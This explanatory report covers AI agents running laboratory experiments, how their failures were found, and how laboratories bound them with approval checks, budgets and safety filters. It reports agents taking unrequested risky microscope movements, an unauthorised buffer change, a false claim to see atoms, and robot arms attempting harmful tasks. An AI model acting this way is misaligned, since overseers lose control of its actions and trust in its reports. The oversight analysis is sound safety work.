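GPT-5 worked on a question that people had given it, but Eve, the drug-screening robot, now chooses some of its own questions. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that they gave the system information on the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with the results of previous studies. The system then identified promising biological questions, recommended experiments to test them, evaluated the results and revised its hypotheses.

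This is more freedom than GPT-5 had, though within a small area. Eve might choose which yeast gene to investigate, but people had already chosen yeast as the subject, and Eve could test only what its equipment could measure. People also decide whether to fund yeast research. King, the senior author of the study, told Wik that human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities, interpreting the broader significance of results and overseeing the ethics.

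It is harder to judge how good Eve's questions were. Wik reports new discoveries without naming any, and doesn't say how many experiments there were or who could halt them. The word "recommend" also leaves it slightly unclear whether somebody approved each experiment first, although the article describes the laboratory as a closed loop.

### Google's false binders

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced both VERID, software that lets AI agents operate laboratory robots, and a search for aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a particular protein. A Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, presents the two projects as one system, in which a promising molecule turned out not to recognise its target. That episode comes from the aptamer project and involved dozens of molecules.

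In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design aptamers for two proteins, thrombin and myoglobin. People chose the proteins, the test, and a budget of about 1,000 candidates in each of three rounds, and the agents chose the DNA sequences. Each round took about ten days, and the laboratory tested about 4,400 sequences in all.

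In the test, the laboratory attached the protein to magnetic beads, mixed in the DNA, pulled the beads out and sequenced whatever had stuck. DNA can also stick to the beads or to almost any protein, so the laboratory ran controls with bare beads and, from the second round, with other proteins.

The early results favoured G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in DNA rich in the base guanine, and the agents kept designing many of them. In the second round, 89 sequences bound myoglobin in the part of the test that compared proteins, but most of them bound nonspecifically, and 72 had been designed for something else. G-quadruplexes designed for thrombin bound myoglobin about twice as often as the sequences designed for myoglobin did.

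An agent worked this out from the raw sequencing counts without human help. It found that 97% of the sequences binding the wrong protein were G-quadruplexes, and it wrote a statistical filter to subtract the effect of the beads. It also found that Boltz-2, a structure-prediction program, gave its best scores to sticky sequences, and concluded that choosing designs by those scores was harmful.

For the third round, the agents then moved 72% of the myoglobin candidates to other shapes, such as hairpins and knots, and cut the plainest G-quadruplexes from 20% of the pool to about 1%. Among new designs, the share that bound myoglobin after correction for the beads rose from 3.7% to 33.5%. Specificity, roughly the share of binders that stuck only to their intended target, rose from 19.1% to 72.4%.

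This is good evidence that an agent can recover from a false lead, although the myoglobin result comes from tests of many sequences mixed together. The laboratory made and tested eight sequences one at a time, all of them for thrombin. It did not check whether the new myoglobin binders would also bind hemoglobin, a closely related protein.

The recovery depended on the controls. Before correction for the beads, the share of myoglobin candidates that at least doubled in abundance rose in every round, from 6.5% to 12.4% to 29.9%. It nearly doubled in the round when specificity collapsed, so an agent that saw only this number would have had good reason to design more sticky DNA. Cutts and colleagues draw the same lesson from a classifier trained on the early, uncorrected data. It learned to score runs of guanine favorably, and its predictions failed on later rounds.

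The agents also suggested changes to the test, such as replacing the potassium and sodium in the buffer with lithium, which would make G-quadruplexes less stable. People kept the buffer the same for all three rounds, which made the rounds easier to compare. At Ginkgo, people had granted many of GPT-5's requests. In both campaigns, the system made suggestions well outside the set of choices it was permitted to make, and people decided what to do with them.

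### Robots, dye and a simulator

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, software for turning a plan into safe robot movements. VERID is a "digital twin", a model that tracks the contents and position of everything on the laboratory bench, and it simulates every set of commands before the robot may run it. An early version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon chose the commands in three tests, which used only food dye and water.

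In the first test, the agent had to dilute four dyes by half at each step, but the measured steps were too small. The agent attributed this to poor mixing. The human operator watched a video filmed from the side and found that the pipette tips were touching the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled. The agent then raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed how it mixed, and the dilutions were almost exactly right.

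The agent did better in the second test. It planned to lower eight tips into a trough, but the simulator calculated that they were 0.8 millimetres too wide to fit and rejected the move. The agent instead mixed the dye with seven tips and left the eighth dry. Later, the eighth channel seemed to deliver far too little dye. The agent halted the work and designed an experiment that kept the first tip dry and used the eighth for mixing, and the shortfall moved to the first channel.

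The eighth channel had been accurate, but the other seven tips had carried extra dye that mixing had left on their inner walls. The change that let the method pass in simulation had therefore also biased the measurements, and the simulator could not detect this because it did not model films of dye. The agent chose a good control experiment by itself, while the operator decided only which of the method's limitations to accept and which to fix.

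The third test ran without supervision. Agents had to identify four unknown dye mixtures using a camera, one plate and a limited number of pipette tips. One agent's estimates got worse over four cycles, and its error score rose from 247 to 307. It concluded that its dye had been too concentrated for the camera and its volumes too small for the pipettes, and it wrote down limits for future runs. Its successor read the notes and had an error score of 58 on a new set of mixtures.

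In effect, one agent had narrowed the options permitted to the next. That is fairly safe to delegate, since the new limits could only remove options. It is less clear whether the notes caused the improvement. In a parallel comparison where agents had to commit to the whole experiment at once, the agent with notes did slightly worse than its predecessor, 162 against 142.

In supervised runs, an operator had to approve each script before the robot could execute it. In the third test, the plate and the number of tips allowed limited how long an agent could continue. 张 reports that Google's researchers still review the DNA sequences, check the plans and watch over the robots, and that Google calls the work a research prototype.

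### The work that people still do

Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, reports that the developers want robots to take over researchers' most laborious tasks. The campaign at Ginkgo only partly fits that description. The robots did the pipetting, but people still grew the bacteria and broke them open, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines. GPT-5 took over much of the intellectual work.

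People also did most of the repairs. Early in the first round, GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture were giving very different amounts of protein, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average on some plates. It could not have fixed this with a list of reagents and volumes. Ginkgo's staff diluted some of the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately, replaced others that were forming solids, and tested the changes by hand. The median spread fell to 17%.

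People also did some of the *checking*. They repeated the most promising reactions in small tubes, because tubes let in more oxygen than the robots' plates and usually yield more protein. The figure of $422 a gram comes from these repeats. OpenAI acknowledges that the project needed human oversight for protocol improvements and reagent handling.

People can do some rescue work remotely. When the A-Lab's robots stop at night, Sisson writes, a graduate student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the fault. That works for faults that trigger an alarm. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) also lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups, which somebody has to notice first, as the operator did with the pipette tips.

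Other "AI scientists" leave even the choice of experiment to people. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* describes the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that designs proteins. The agents lack information about a laboratory's equipment and its staff's interests, so the bench scientists choose among the agents' recommendations. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, interprets laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments.

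### Who made which decision

In all four projects below, software chose the individual experiments, although people sometimes approved or filtered its choices. Software has also taken over parts of other decisions, such as which questions about yeast Eve investigated and which rules the aptamer agents used to recognise a false binder.

In every case, people chose the field of research and supplied the equipment and materials. People also ended the campaigns and had the power to widen their limits, wherever the accounts include these details. The one exception was GPT-5's unauthorised change to the buffer.

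| Decision | GPT-5 with Ginkgo | Eve at Chalmers | Google's aptamer search | VERID dye tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | AI system, within yeast biology | People | People; the agent chose what to investigate when results looked wrong |
| Objective | People: lowest cost per gram | Not reported | People asked for binders; agents wrote the filter for false ones | People |
| Permitted set | People; GPT-5 suggested reagents | People limited it to yeast and Eve's equipment | People fixed the test and the buffer; agents could design any suitable DNA | People set the equipment and budget; agents added limits of their own |
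| Pick | GPT-5, subject to automatic checks and a selection step | AI system; human approval not reported | Agents, with researchers reviewing sequences | Agent, with an operator's approval in supervised runs |
| Stopping rule | People, after six rounds | Not reported | People, after three rounds | People set a fixed budget in the third test; the agent halted work in the second |
| Power to change | People, except for one error that the checks missed | People set research priorities; otherwise not reported | People, who kept the buffer despite the agents' suggestions | In the second test, the operator chose which limitations to accept |

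## What has gone wrong in automated laboratories?

The failures on public record fall into four kinds. Laboratories have drawn wrong conclusions from their data, AI agents have taken steps that nobody requested, and robots have failed to carry out commands and nobody noticed. The fourth kind is physical danger to people or equipment, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from tests rather than accidents.

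### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

The A-Lab, a self-driving materials laboratory in Berkeley, is the best-documented case of a disputed conclusion. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous operation. Calculations had suggested that the targets would be stable. Language models trained on the chemical literature proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Software then judged whether each attempt had worked and changed the recipe if it had not.

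The software based that judgement on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, and the pattern of peaks depends on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a powder, a chemist adjusts a model of the suspected crystal until the calculated peaks fit the measured ones. The A-Lab had automated this step, which is called Rietveld refinement.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected to the A-Lab paper on social media soon after it came out, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a fuller analysis (Chemistry World, 2024). *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented that analysis and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It covers 43 compounds, which are the original count plus two added with human help. The A-Lab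 team had reported that the target made up more than half of the powder for 36 of them. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in the analysis of 35 of those 36.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the measured peaks very poorly | 18 |
| The fitted structure was not the one originally predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
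| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common error is mistaking a known disordered material for a new ordered one. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions in a repeating pattern, whereas in a disordered crystal two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's targets came from calculations that considered only ordered crystals, so the target list could contain this error.

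One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in separate positions. That arrangement would produce an extra peak near 21.1°, which the measured pattern lacks. The spacing between the atoms also points to a random mixture of the kind chemists have studied for years. The spacing is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's powder it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second. A random mixture with the recipe's three parts magnesium to one part nickel should have almost exactly that spacing.

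A careful look at the data was enough in that case, but it would not have been for a compound of lead, antimony and tin. An atom scatters X-rays according to how many electrons it has, and tin and antimony differ by only one, so the ordered and disordered versions of the compound have almost identical diffraction patterns. No software could have told them apart from those patterns. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab had probably made the disordered version, a relative of Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

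They also object to how the A-Lab tested its hypotheses. A good match between the target and the measured peaks is weak evidence if a known material, or a mixture of several, would match just as well. A chemist who claims to have made a new material should therefore first try to explain the peaks with known ones. The critics do this for many of the compounds and usually find that known materials are enough.

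Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab team, answered Palgrave's first objections in December 2023, before the fuller critique appeared. According to Chemistry World, Ceder supplied extra data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He granted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, not what the best human can do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* says the new evidence supports the claim that the compounds had the right ingredients. That evidence does not answer the objection about order, because a disordered crystal can contain the same elements in the same proportions as an ordered one.

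Szymanski and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in 2026. They report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes. Diffraction alone was inconclusive for the other four, which they no longer count as successes. The team also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They now explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials".

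This settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour. The two sides still disagree widely about how many identifications were correct. The correction upholds 90% of them, while Leeman and colleagues think most were wrong. Reviewers checked the re-analysis, but when two structures give nearly the same pattern, re-analysing that pattern cannot show which one is present. That would require a different kind of measurement.

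The A-Lab took 17 days to produce its results, and people took more than two years to correct them.

### Why a misread result spoils the next choice

In an ordinary laboratory, a mistaken identification leads to a mistaken paper, but in the A-Lab it could also misdirect the robots' next experiment, because the software changed a recipe only when it classified the last attempt as a failure.

Suppose the target is an ordered crystal that forms only with slow cooling. The first recipe cools the powder quickly and produces the disordered version. If the software mistakes this for the target, it moves on to another target and never tries slow cooling, so the error prevents the experiment that might have exposed it. If the software instead misses a target that is present, it will abandon a recipe that worked and use its remaining attempts on worse ones.

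Repeating the experiment does not help much. Random measurement error tends to average out over several runs, but a program that cannot detect disorder will make the same mistake with the same powder every time. The uncertainty of a statistical model fitted to those readings would shrink with each repeat. Under the rules that favour uncertain experiments, the software would be even less likely to return to that recipe.

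A person could spot the false angle of 180° in the droplet campaign's records. The A-Lab's misreadings would have been harder to notice because they looked like successes, and a laboratory has little reason to re-examine apparent successes unless something contradicts them, as the control experiments did in Google's aptamer search.

### Steps that nobody requested

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it. The tip sits on a flexible arm called a cantilever, and a careless movement can ruin both the tip and the sample. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) put language models in control of a real microscope and gave them a set of 100 tasks called AFMBench. Some tasks needed only the instrument's documentation, while others also needed image analysis or calculation. Sixty-nine required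 more than one software tool.

GPT-4o completed 65% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48%, Llama 3.3 39% and GPT-3.5 33%. Claude's result surprised the researchers because it had beaten the other models on written questions about materials. Its main weakness was choosing which of two specialised agents should do a job, a skill that written questions do not test.

More troublingly, the agents also did things they had not been asked to do. When GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, it also made potentially risky tip movements, and it performed additional actions when told to capture an image and calculate the surface's friction. Other models behaved similarly. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agents may have been acting from memory instead of following the instructions.

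It is hard to tell how common this was. The paper reports that GPT-4o made errors in following instructions in 15% of its attempts. However, the paper's error categories add up to 38%, while the stated total is 29%, perhaps because some attempts contained several errors.

Sleepwalking exposes a gap in campaign approval. GPT-4o was allowed to move the tip, because the microscope can't take pictures otherwise. The movement was wrong only because nobody wanted it at that moment. Checking actions against a list of allowed ones cannot catch this mistake unless the check also covers what the person has asked for.

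The models in AFMBench date from 2024 or earlier, and much better ones are now available. In the closest recent comparison, *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026), two researchers at the microscope manufacturer Zeiss, ran 1,949 tests of AI agents on an X-ray microscope. Systems that divided the work between two agents more often exceeded their limits on time or number of actions. Johnson and Abshire connect this with the earlier finding that agents may carry on after a task is effectively complete. Single agents more often failed a different check because they finished the job without using the expected tool. That could be harmless, or even sensible, but it means that agents may not follow a procedure that people have approved.

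*Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on repairing the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can take an expert hours. The microscope can show individual atoms only if its tip ends in a single sharp point. The operator reshapes a bad tip by knocking it gently against the sample or applying a voltage pulse, and nobody can predict whether a particular attempt will improve it. Claude Opus 5 once applied two identical pulses in a row, and the first made the tip worse while the second sharpened it.

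After some training from a human operator, each model took a bad tip and made it good enough to resolve atoms, without further messages. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 71 minutes. On its own initiative, it also used a setting for the knocking procedure that was a tenth of the one the operator had taught. This treated the tip more gently and seems to have been an improvement.

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Johnson and Abshire counted unrequested steps, so how often the newer agents take them is an open question. These agents are clearly more capable than those in AFMBench, but capability alone does not settle the question, because an agent needs some skill to take a plausible extra step at all.

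### When the command and the action differ

The agents working with the tunnelling microscope had more trouble when the equipment broke. The motor that moves the tip across the sample jammed, and the operator did not mention it. The agent noticed something odd, guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and ordered longer moves. Later it realised that it could not infer how far the tip had moved from the number of steps it had ordered. The operator eventually disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage, but even then 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres.

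When the instructions warned of the jam in advance, Claude Opus 5 behaved very differently, taking shorter walks and checking the position after each. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, was given the same instructions but soon went back to walks of up to 3,000 steps and failed the task.

In another run, the operator deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent. The agent first reported that it could see the atoms, but the operator rejected this. It then tried every procedure it had, attributed the problem to a second point on the tip, and stopped. It deserves some credit for stopping. The operator took over and could not get a good image either, and the measurements may not have contained enough information for anyone to identify the bend.

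A liquid-handling robot's pipette may draw up an air bubble or leave half its liquid behind while the software records a normal transfer. Expensive machines detect many such faults by measuring the pressure in each pipette. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot that is popular in university laboratories, has no such sensor. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these failures produce bad data without an error message.

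The first part of AEGIS, a checking system for the OT-2 robot, uses a language model to compare the robot's program with 22 written rules before a run. One rule requires a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that is supposed to contain no DNA. A program that breaks this rule will still run, but it may contaminate the control and make the whole experiment uninterpretable.

Setty and colleagues tested this part on 24 programs, 13 of which contained a planted mistake. With the rules, all five language models found all 13. They also flagged two official tutorial programs that were supposed to be correct but turned out to reuse a tip improperly. Apart from these, each model raised one to three false alarms. Without the rules, the models still found every planted mistake but raised three to eight false alarms each. Every planted mistake broke a rule already on the list, so the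 test shows that the system enforces known rules well but gives little evidence about whether it catches mistakes that no rule covers.

The second part of AEGIS points an ordinary webcam at the pipette. Software compares four pictures from each transfer with pictures of normal transfers and flags any that look unusual. It caught 23 of 36 deliberately botched transfers. It detected five of the six in which the pipette dispensed nothing, but only one of the six with an air bubble. It also flagged six of ten normal transfers.

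That false alarm rate would be a serious nuisance in a working laboratory, where most transfers are normal. On a 96-well plate with two faulty wells, the same rates would produce about 56 false alarms and one or two true ones. AEGIS therefore pauses the robot only after a second model, which can interpret images, confirms the alarm.

In live trials with red and yellow dye, the complete system caught three of five partial transfers of each colour. When Setty and colleagues sent every transfer to the image model, it caught all five of each. With water, the complete system caught none of five, and sending every transfer to the model caught one. Clear liquid in a clear plastic tip is hard to see on a webcam, which is a considerable limitation because many laboratory reagents are as clear as water. A pause also took about 13 seconds to take effect.

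A more capable model might interpret such pictures better. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 756 questions written from real laboratory records. Each supplies evidence, such as a photograph or spectrum, and asks what is happening or what to do next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of eight models, with 45.8%. On a subset of 100 questions, even researchers with PhDs averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.0% for undergraduates. Replacing the pictures with unrelated ones roughly halved the models' average score, so the models were using the evidence. Their most common errors were misreading it or recommending something that did not fit it.

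On this evidence, a good model judges photographs about as reliably as a trained chemist. But a chemist in the room can also pick up the flask or look at the robot from another side. The operator got a side view from a video, which showed what was wrong with the dye dilutions.

### Physical hazards

Some of the danger in an automated laboratory comes from the machinery. Eve's robotic arm can move at several metres per second, and King says in Nature's *Inside the ‘self-driving’ lab revolution* (2026) that the team usually runs it more slowly because at full speed "it's too scary". Factories have long dealt with this kind of hazard with barriers and speed limits.

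An AI system that chooses its own experiments can add less familiar hazards, since it may combine chemicals that nobody in the building has combined before. Most of the evidence on this comes from question-and-answer tests. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) photographed 164 laboratory tasks through a robot's cameras. Some tasks were harmless, and others were dangerous enough that the robot should refuse them. The researchers then asked models to identify the hazards and plan what to do.

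On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76% and people scored 92%. The gap widened when the models had to describe the hazards and write the plan themselves, with GPT-5.2 scoring 54% on overall safety and people scoring 87%. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in about a third of the riskier scenes, compared with 23% for Gemini 3 Pro and under 6% for people. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may well do better. The difference between the two formats is probably the more lasting lesson, because a robot in a laboratory has to identify hazards without a list of options.

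Some hazards also become visible only when several measurements are read together. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gave readings from several sensors to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were nearly perfect at noticing when one sensor exceeded its limit, but none gave a precautionary warning when several readings were high at once and each was still below its own limit. In the earlier pressure vessel example, this would be like ignoring a pressure of 4.8 bar, a rising temperature and a trace of gas because no single reading had exceeded its limit.

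Recognising a hazard also does not help if the agent proceeds anyway. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reports on robot arms controlled by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models attempted harmful tasks, including mixing chemicals, without anyone having to trick them past their safety training. The arms were not in a laboratory, and the people giving the instructions were testing whether the models would refuse. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an agent's own judgement as the last protection against a bad instruction.

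There seems to be no public account of an injury, fire or explosion caused by an AI system's choice of experiment. The events closest to a near-miss are minor, such as GPT-4o's risky tip movements and the plate at Ginkgo with a negative volume of water.

The lack of reports is some evidence that self-driving laboratories aren't regularly sending people to hospital, since some of those cases would probably have become known. But it is weak evidence that serious accidents are rare enough. If 300 campaigns had run without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per campaign, since a rate of 1% would produce no accidents in 300 campaigns about 5% of the time. Nobody seems to have published a count of campaigns, so even this rough calculation lacks a firm starting number.

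The best-documented experiments were mostly mild, and staff were often nearby, so their safety record is weak evidence of what would happen if an agent could choose among flammable solvents overnight.

Near-misses are even less likely to become public than accidents. Palgrave and Schoop could challenge the A-Lab because its team had published the diffraction patterns, and the critics reconstructed the measurements from the printed graphs. If an agent opens a valve at the wrong moment and a technician closes it in time, outsiders have no comparable evidence to examine. Researchers noticed GPT-4o's tip movements because they were looking for errors. A laboratory that only wanted the cantilever changed would have found the new one in place and might never have read the log.

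## How do laboratories limit what an AI agent may do?

Laboratories can put software between the agent and the instrument that carries out the agent's requests only if they fall within limits people have approved. This can stop an agent from using an unapproved method or exceeding its budget, but it probably would not have stopped GPT-4o's stray tip movements.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a Toronto campaign to find the best way to make a dye. The AI agent proposed a plate of 28 small wells, with six oxidising agents at four doses each and four controls. Chemists reviewed the design and mixed every reaction by hand. The AI agent then decided which wells to measure and in what order, and interpreted the results. Each measurement, called an injection, sends a tiny sample from one well through an instrument that separates the molecules and identifies them by mass.

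The agent also drafted its own limits from the researcher's request. The researcher checked and approved them once for the whole campaign.

### Twelve refusals

Software on the laboratory's server compared each request with the approved limits, and the database confirmed that the sample existed. The instrument's computer then checked that the method was on an approved list and that the instrument was free.

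The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. A tool call is anything the agent does through software, including reading a file, so most of these calls were not requests to run the instrument.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 | A measurement without permission |
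| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for it |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending budget twice on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Each time, the software gave a reason and the agent adjusted. For example, after the software refused to run a measurement that the researcher had not yet switched on, the agent posted the request for the researcher to review.

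Most of these refusals appear to have kept operations from interfering with one another. To its credit, the agent never requested an unapproved method or more injections than its budget allowed, so the campaign did not test those two checks.

The budget also left out 12 runs beyond the campaign's 20 injections. The agent had submitted 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and there was one blank run. These did no harm here, but a budget is a firm limit only if it counts runs submitted by every route to the instrument.

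### Finding the best of 28 wells

The researcher eventually asked for every well to be measured, so the live campaign could not show how good the agent's choices are when it has to leave some out. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for a well only after the agent had selected it. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets from 1 to 28 injections.

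The agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5, typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. When allowed eight or more injections, the agent identified the best well every time. It succeeded in two campaigns out of three when allowed four, and never when allowed only one or two.

Random order is an easy standard to beat, though. The best well contained the highest dose of potassium permanganate, so a chemist who measured the highest dose of each oxidant first would have reached it by the sixth injection at the latest. The agent's choices in the replays were sensible, but a language model may not have been needed to make them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the agent with simple rules or with Bayesian optimisation.

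The budget also changed how the agent searched. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and did not reach the best one until the 21st. This was a single run, so it may not be typical. Still, someone who approves a generous budget as a precaution may get a different search from the one they expected.

### Checks that ignore the chemistry

The Toronto software controlled access to the instrument but did not assess whether an experiment was dangerous. That was acceptable because people had prepared the reactions and stopped them chemically before the agent measured anything. Liu and colleagues would like the agent to choose the next reaction as well, but the same checks would not distinguish a hazardous mixture from a harmless one.

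The emergency stop, which nobody used during the campaign, blocks new requests but lets a running injection finish. This is fine for a measurement that takes a few minutes, but in a heated reactor the operation already running may be the dangerous one.

The researcher raised the budget outside the approval step, which turned out to be unnecessary because the campaign used exactly the 20 injections first approved. Still, people are more likely to go around the approval step when the software gives them no way to amend a limit.

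Laboratories can add a check on the chemistry in several ways. ChemCrow, a language-model system for chemists, compares requested compounds with lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors, and uses standard hazard classes to flag explosives. VERID, a laboratory simulator built by Delley and colleagues, contains a table of incompatible chemicals and is designed to reject combinations that could react dangerously. Its published tests used only dye and water, so they provide little evidence of how good the table is.

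A list covers only the hazards that somebody has entered. Liu and colleagues suggest that another AI agent, El Agente Seguro, assess hazards before the researcher approves a campaign. This seems like the right moment, because the researcher can still remove a reagent or lower a temperature. The agent may well notice dangers that are missing from a list. But language models have often underestimated laboratory hazards in tests, so the agent's approval should not count as proof that a reaction is safe.

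### Changing a command to keep it safe

The Toronto software could accept, defer or refuse a request. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety design for self-driving laboratories, with a filter that can also change a request.

People first define an *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate. In a laboratory it is the set of states x that satisfy every constraint:

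C = {x : c₁(x) ≤ 0, c₂(x) ≤ 0, …, c<sub>m</sub>(x) ≤ 0}

The state x includes temperatures, pressures, and the positions of equipment and materials. For a vessel limited to 80 °C and 5 bar, c₁ is T − 80 and c₂ is p − 5. Other constraints can keep incompatible chemicals apart or keep a robot arm out of a certain space. The domain differs from the permitted set because it describes the laboratory's condition, not the agent's choices. Switching on a heater may be permitted, but leaving it on too long would take the vessel outside the domain.

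The filter then makes the smallest change to a command that will keep the system inside. Suppose a heater warms a vessel by u degrees per minute, and each minute the vessel loses 5% of the difference between its temperature and that of a 20 °C room. The temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = u − 0.05 (T − 20)

The safety margin is h = 80 − T. Suppose the engineers let this margin shrink by at most 10% of its current size per minute, so that the vessel has to warm more slowly as it nears the limit. The temperature may then rise by at most 0.1 (80 − T) degrees per minute, and the heater command must satisfy

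u ≤ 0.1 (80 − T) + 0.05 (T − 20)

If the agent's command satisfies this condition, the filter leaves it alone. If not, the filter substitutes the closest value that does.

| Temperature | Fastest rise allowed | Heat lost to the room | Agent asks for 3 | Agent asks for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 72 °C | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 80 °C | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

All rates are in degrees per minute, and the last two columns give the heating that the filter allows. If the agent kept requesting 10 degrees per minute, starting at 60 °C, the margin would fall from 20 degrees to about 7 after ten minutes and about 1 after thirty, but it would never reach zero.

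With several controls and limits, the filter chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u<sub>AI</sub>‖², where u<sub>AI</sub> is the agent's request, while keeping dh<sub>j</sub>/dt ≥ −α(h<sub>j</sub>) for every limit j. The function α sets how fast the system may approach a limit. In the heating example, α(h) is 0.1h.

Even a small change that a filter makes to an agent's command can alter the experiment substantially. A chemist studying rapid heating, for example, would learn little from a run at 4 degrees per minute. The laboratory also has to record the command the filter sent, not the one the agent requested.

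### What is proved and what is proposed

Control theorists have proved that a system that starts inside the safe region and always satisfies the filter's condition will stay inside. The proof requires an accurate equation for how the system responds to each command, whereas the safe exploration methods described earlier learn where the danger is.

The heating equation, for instance, leaves out heat from the reaction itself. Suppose the reaction adds 4 degrees per minute at 80 °C. The filter would still let the heater add 3 degrees per minute, which balances the heat lost to the room, so the vessel would keep warming at 4 degrees per minute and exceed the limit.

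Correcting the equation would not be enough. At 80 °C the reaction now produces more heat than the room removes, so the temperature would rise even with the heater off, and no heater command could satisfy the condition. The theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that a safe command exists at every point in the safe region. The chemist would have to add cooling, use less reagent or add it more slowly.

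The proof also assumes that the software monitors and corrects the system continuously. At 60 °C, the filter allows the temperature to rise by 4 degrees per minute. If it checked only every 15 minutes and left the heater at that setting in between, the vessel would pass 80 °C after about 14 minutes. Checking every second would avoid this if the thermometer and heater respond quickly enough.

*Safe-SDL* sets out a procedure for each laboratory command. The software logs the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulation against the limits, carries out the operation, and confirms the result. In one example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the request, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

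*Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented case but does not identify the laboratory, the reaction or the date. It also lists incidents in other automated laboratories, including reactions that overheated under conditions an AI system had recommended and biological procedures that compromised containment. These would be more serious than any failure described in the previous section, but the paper gives too little detail for anyone to check them. It leaves empirical results from deployment to a later version.

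In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a more detailed design, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which still describes the safety gate as proposed. The gate would monitor temperature, the robot's contact force and its distance from glassware, and would block the next action if a margin became too small or a sensor reading too old. The basic control software exists, but systematic safety tests on real hardware have not yet been done. Separate controls and human approval would handle chemical, pressure and biological hazards that the written limits don't cover.

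They plan to introduce faults deliberately, count how many dangerous actions the gate stops and how many harmless ones it blocks, and measure how long the system takes to reach a safe state. This would be much better evidence than a long run without accidents, which might only mean that nothing had tested the gate.

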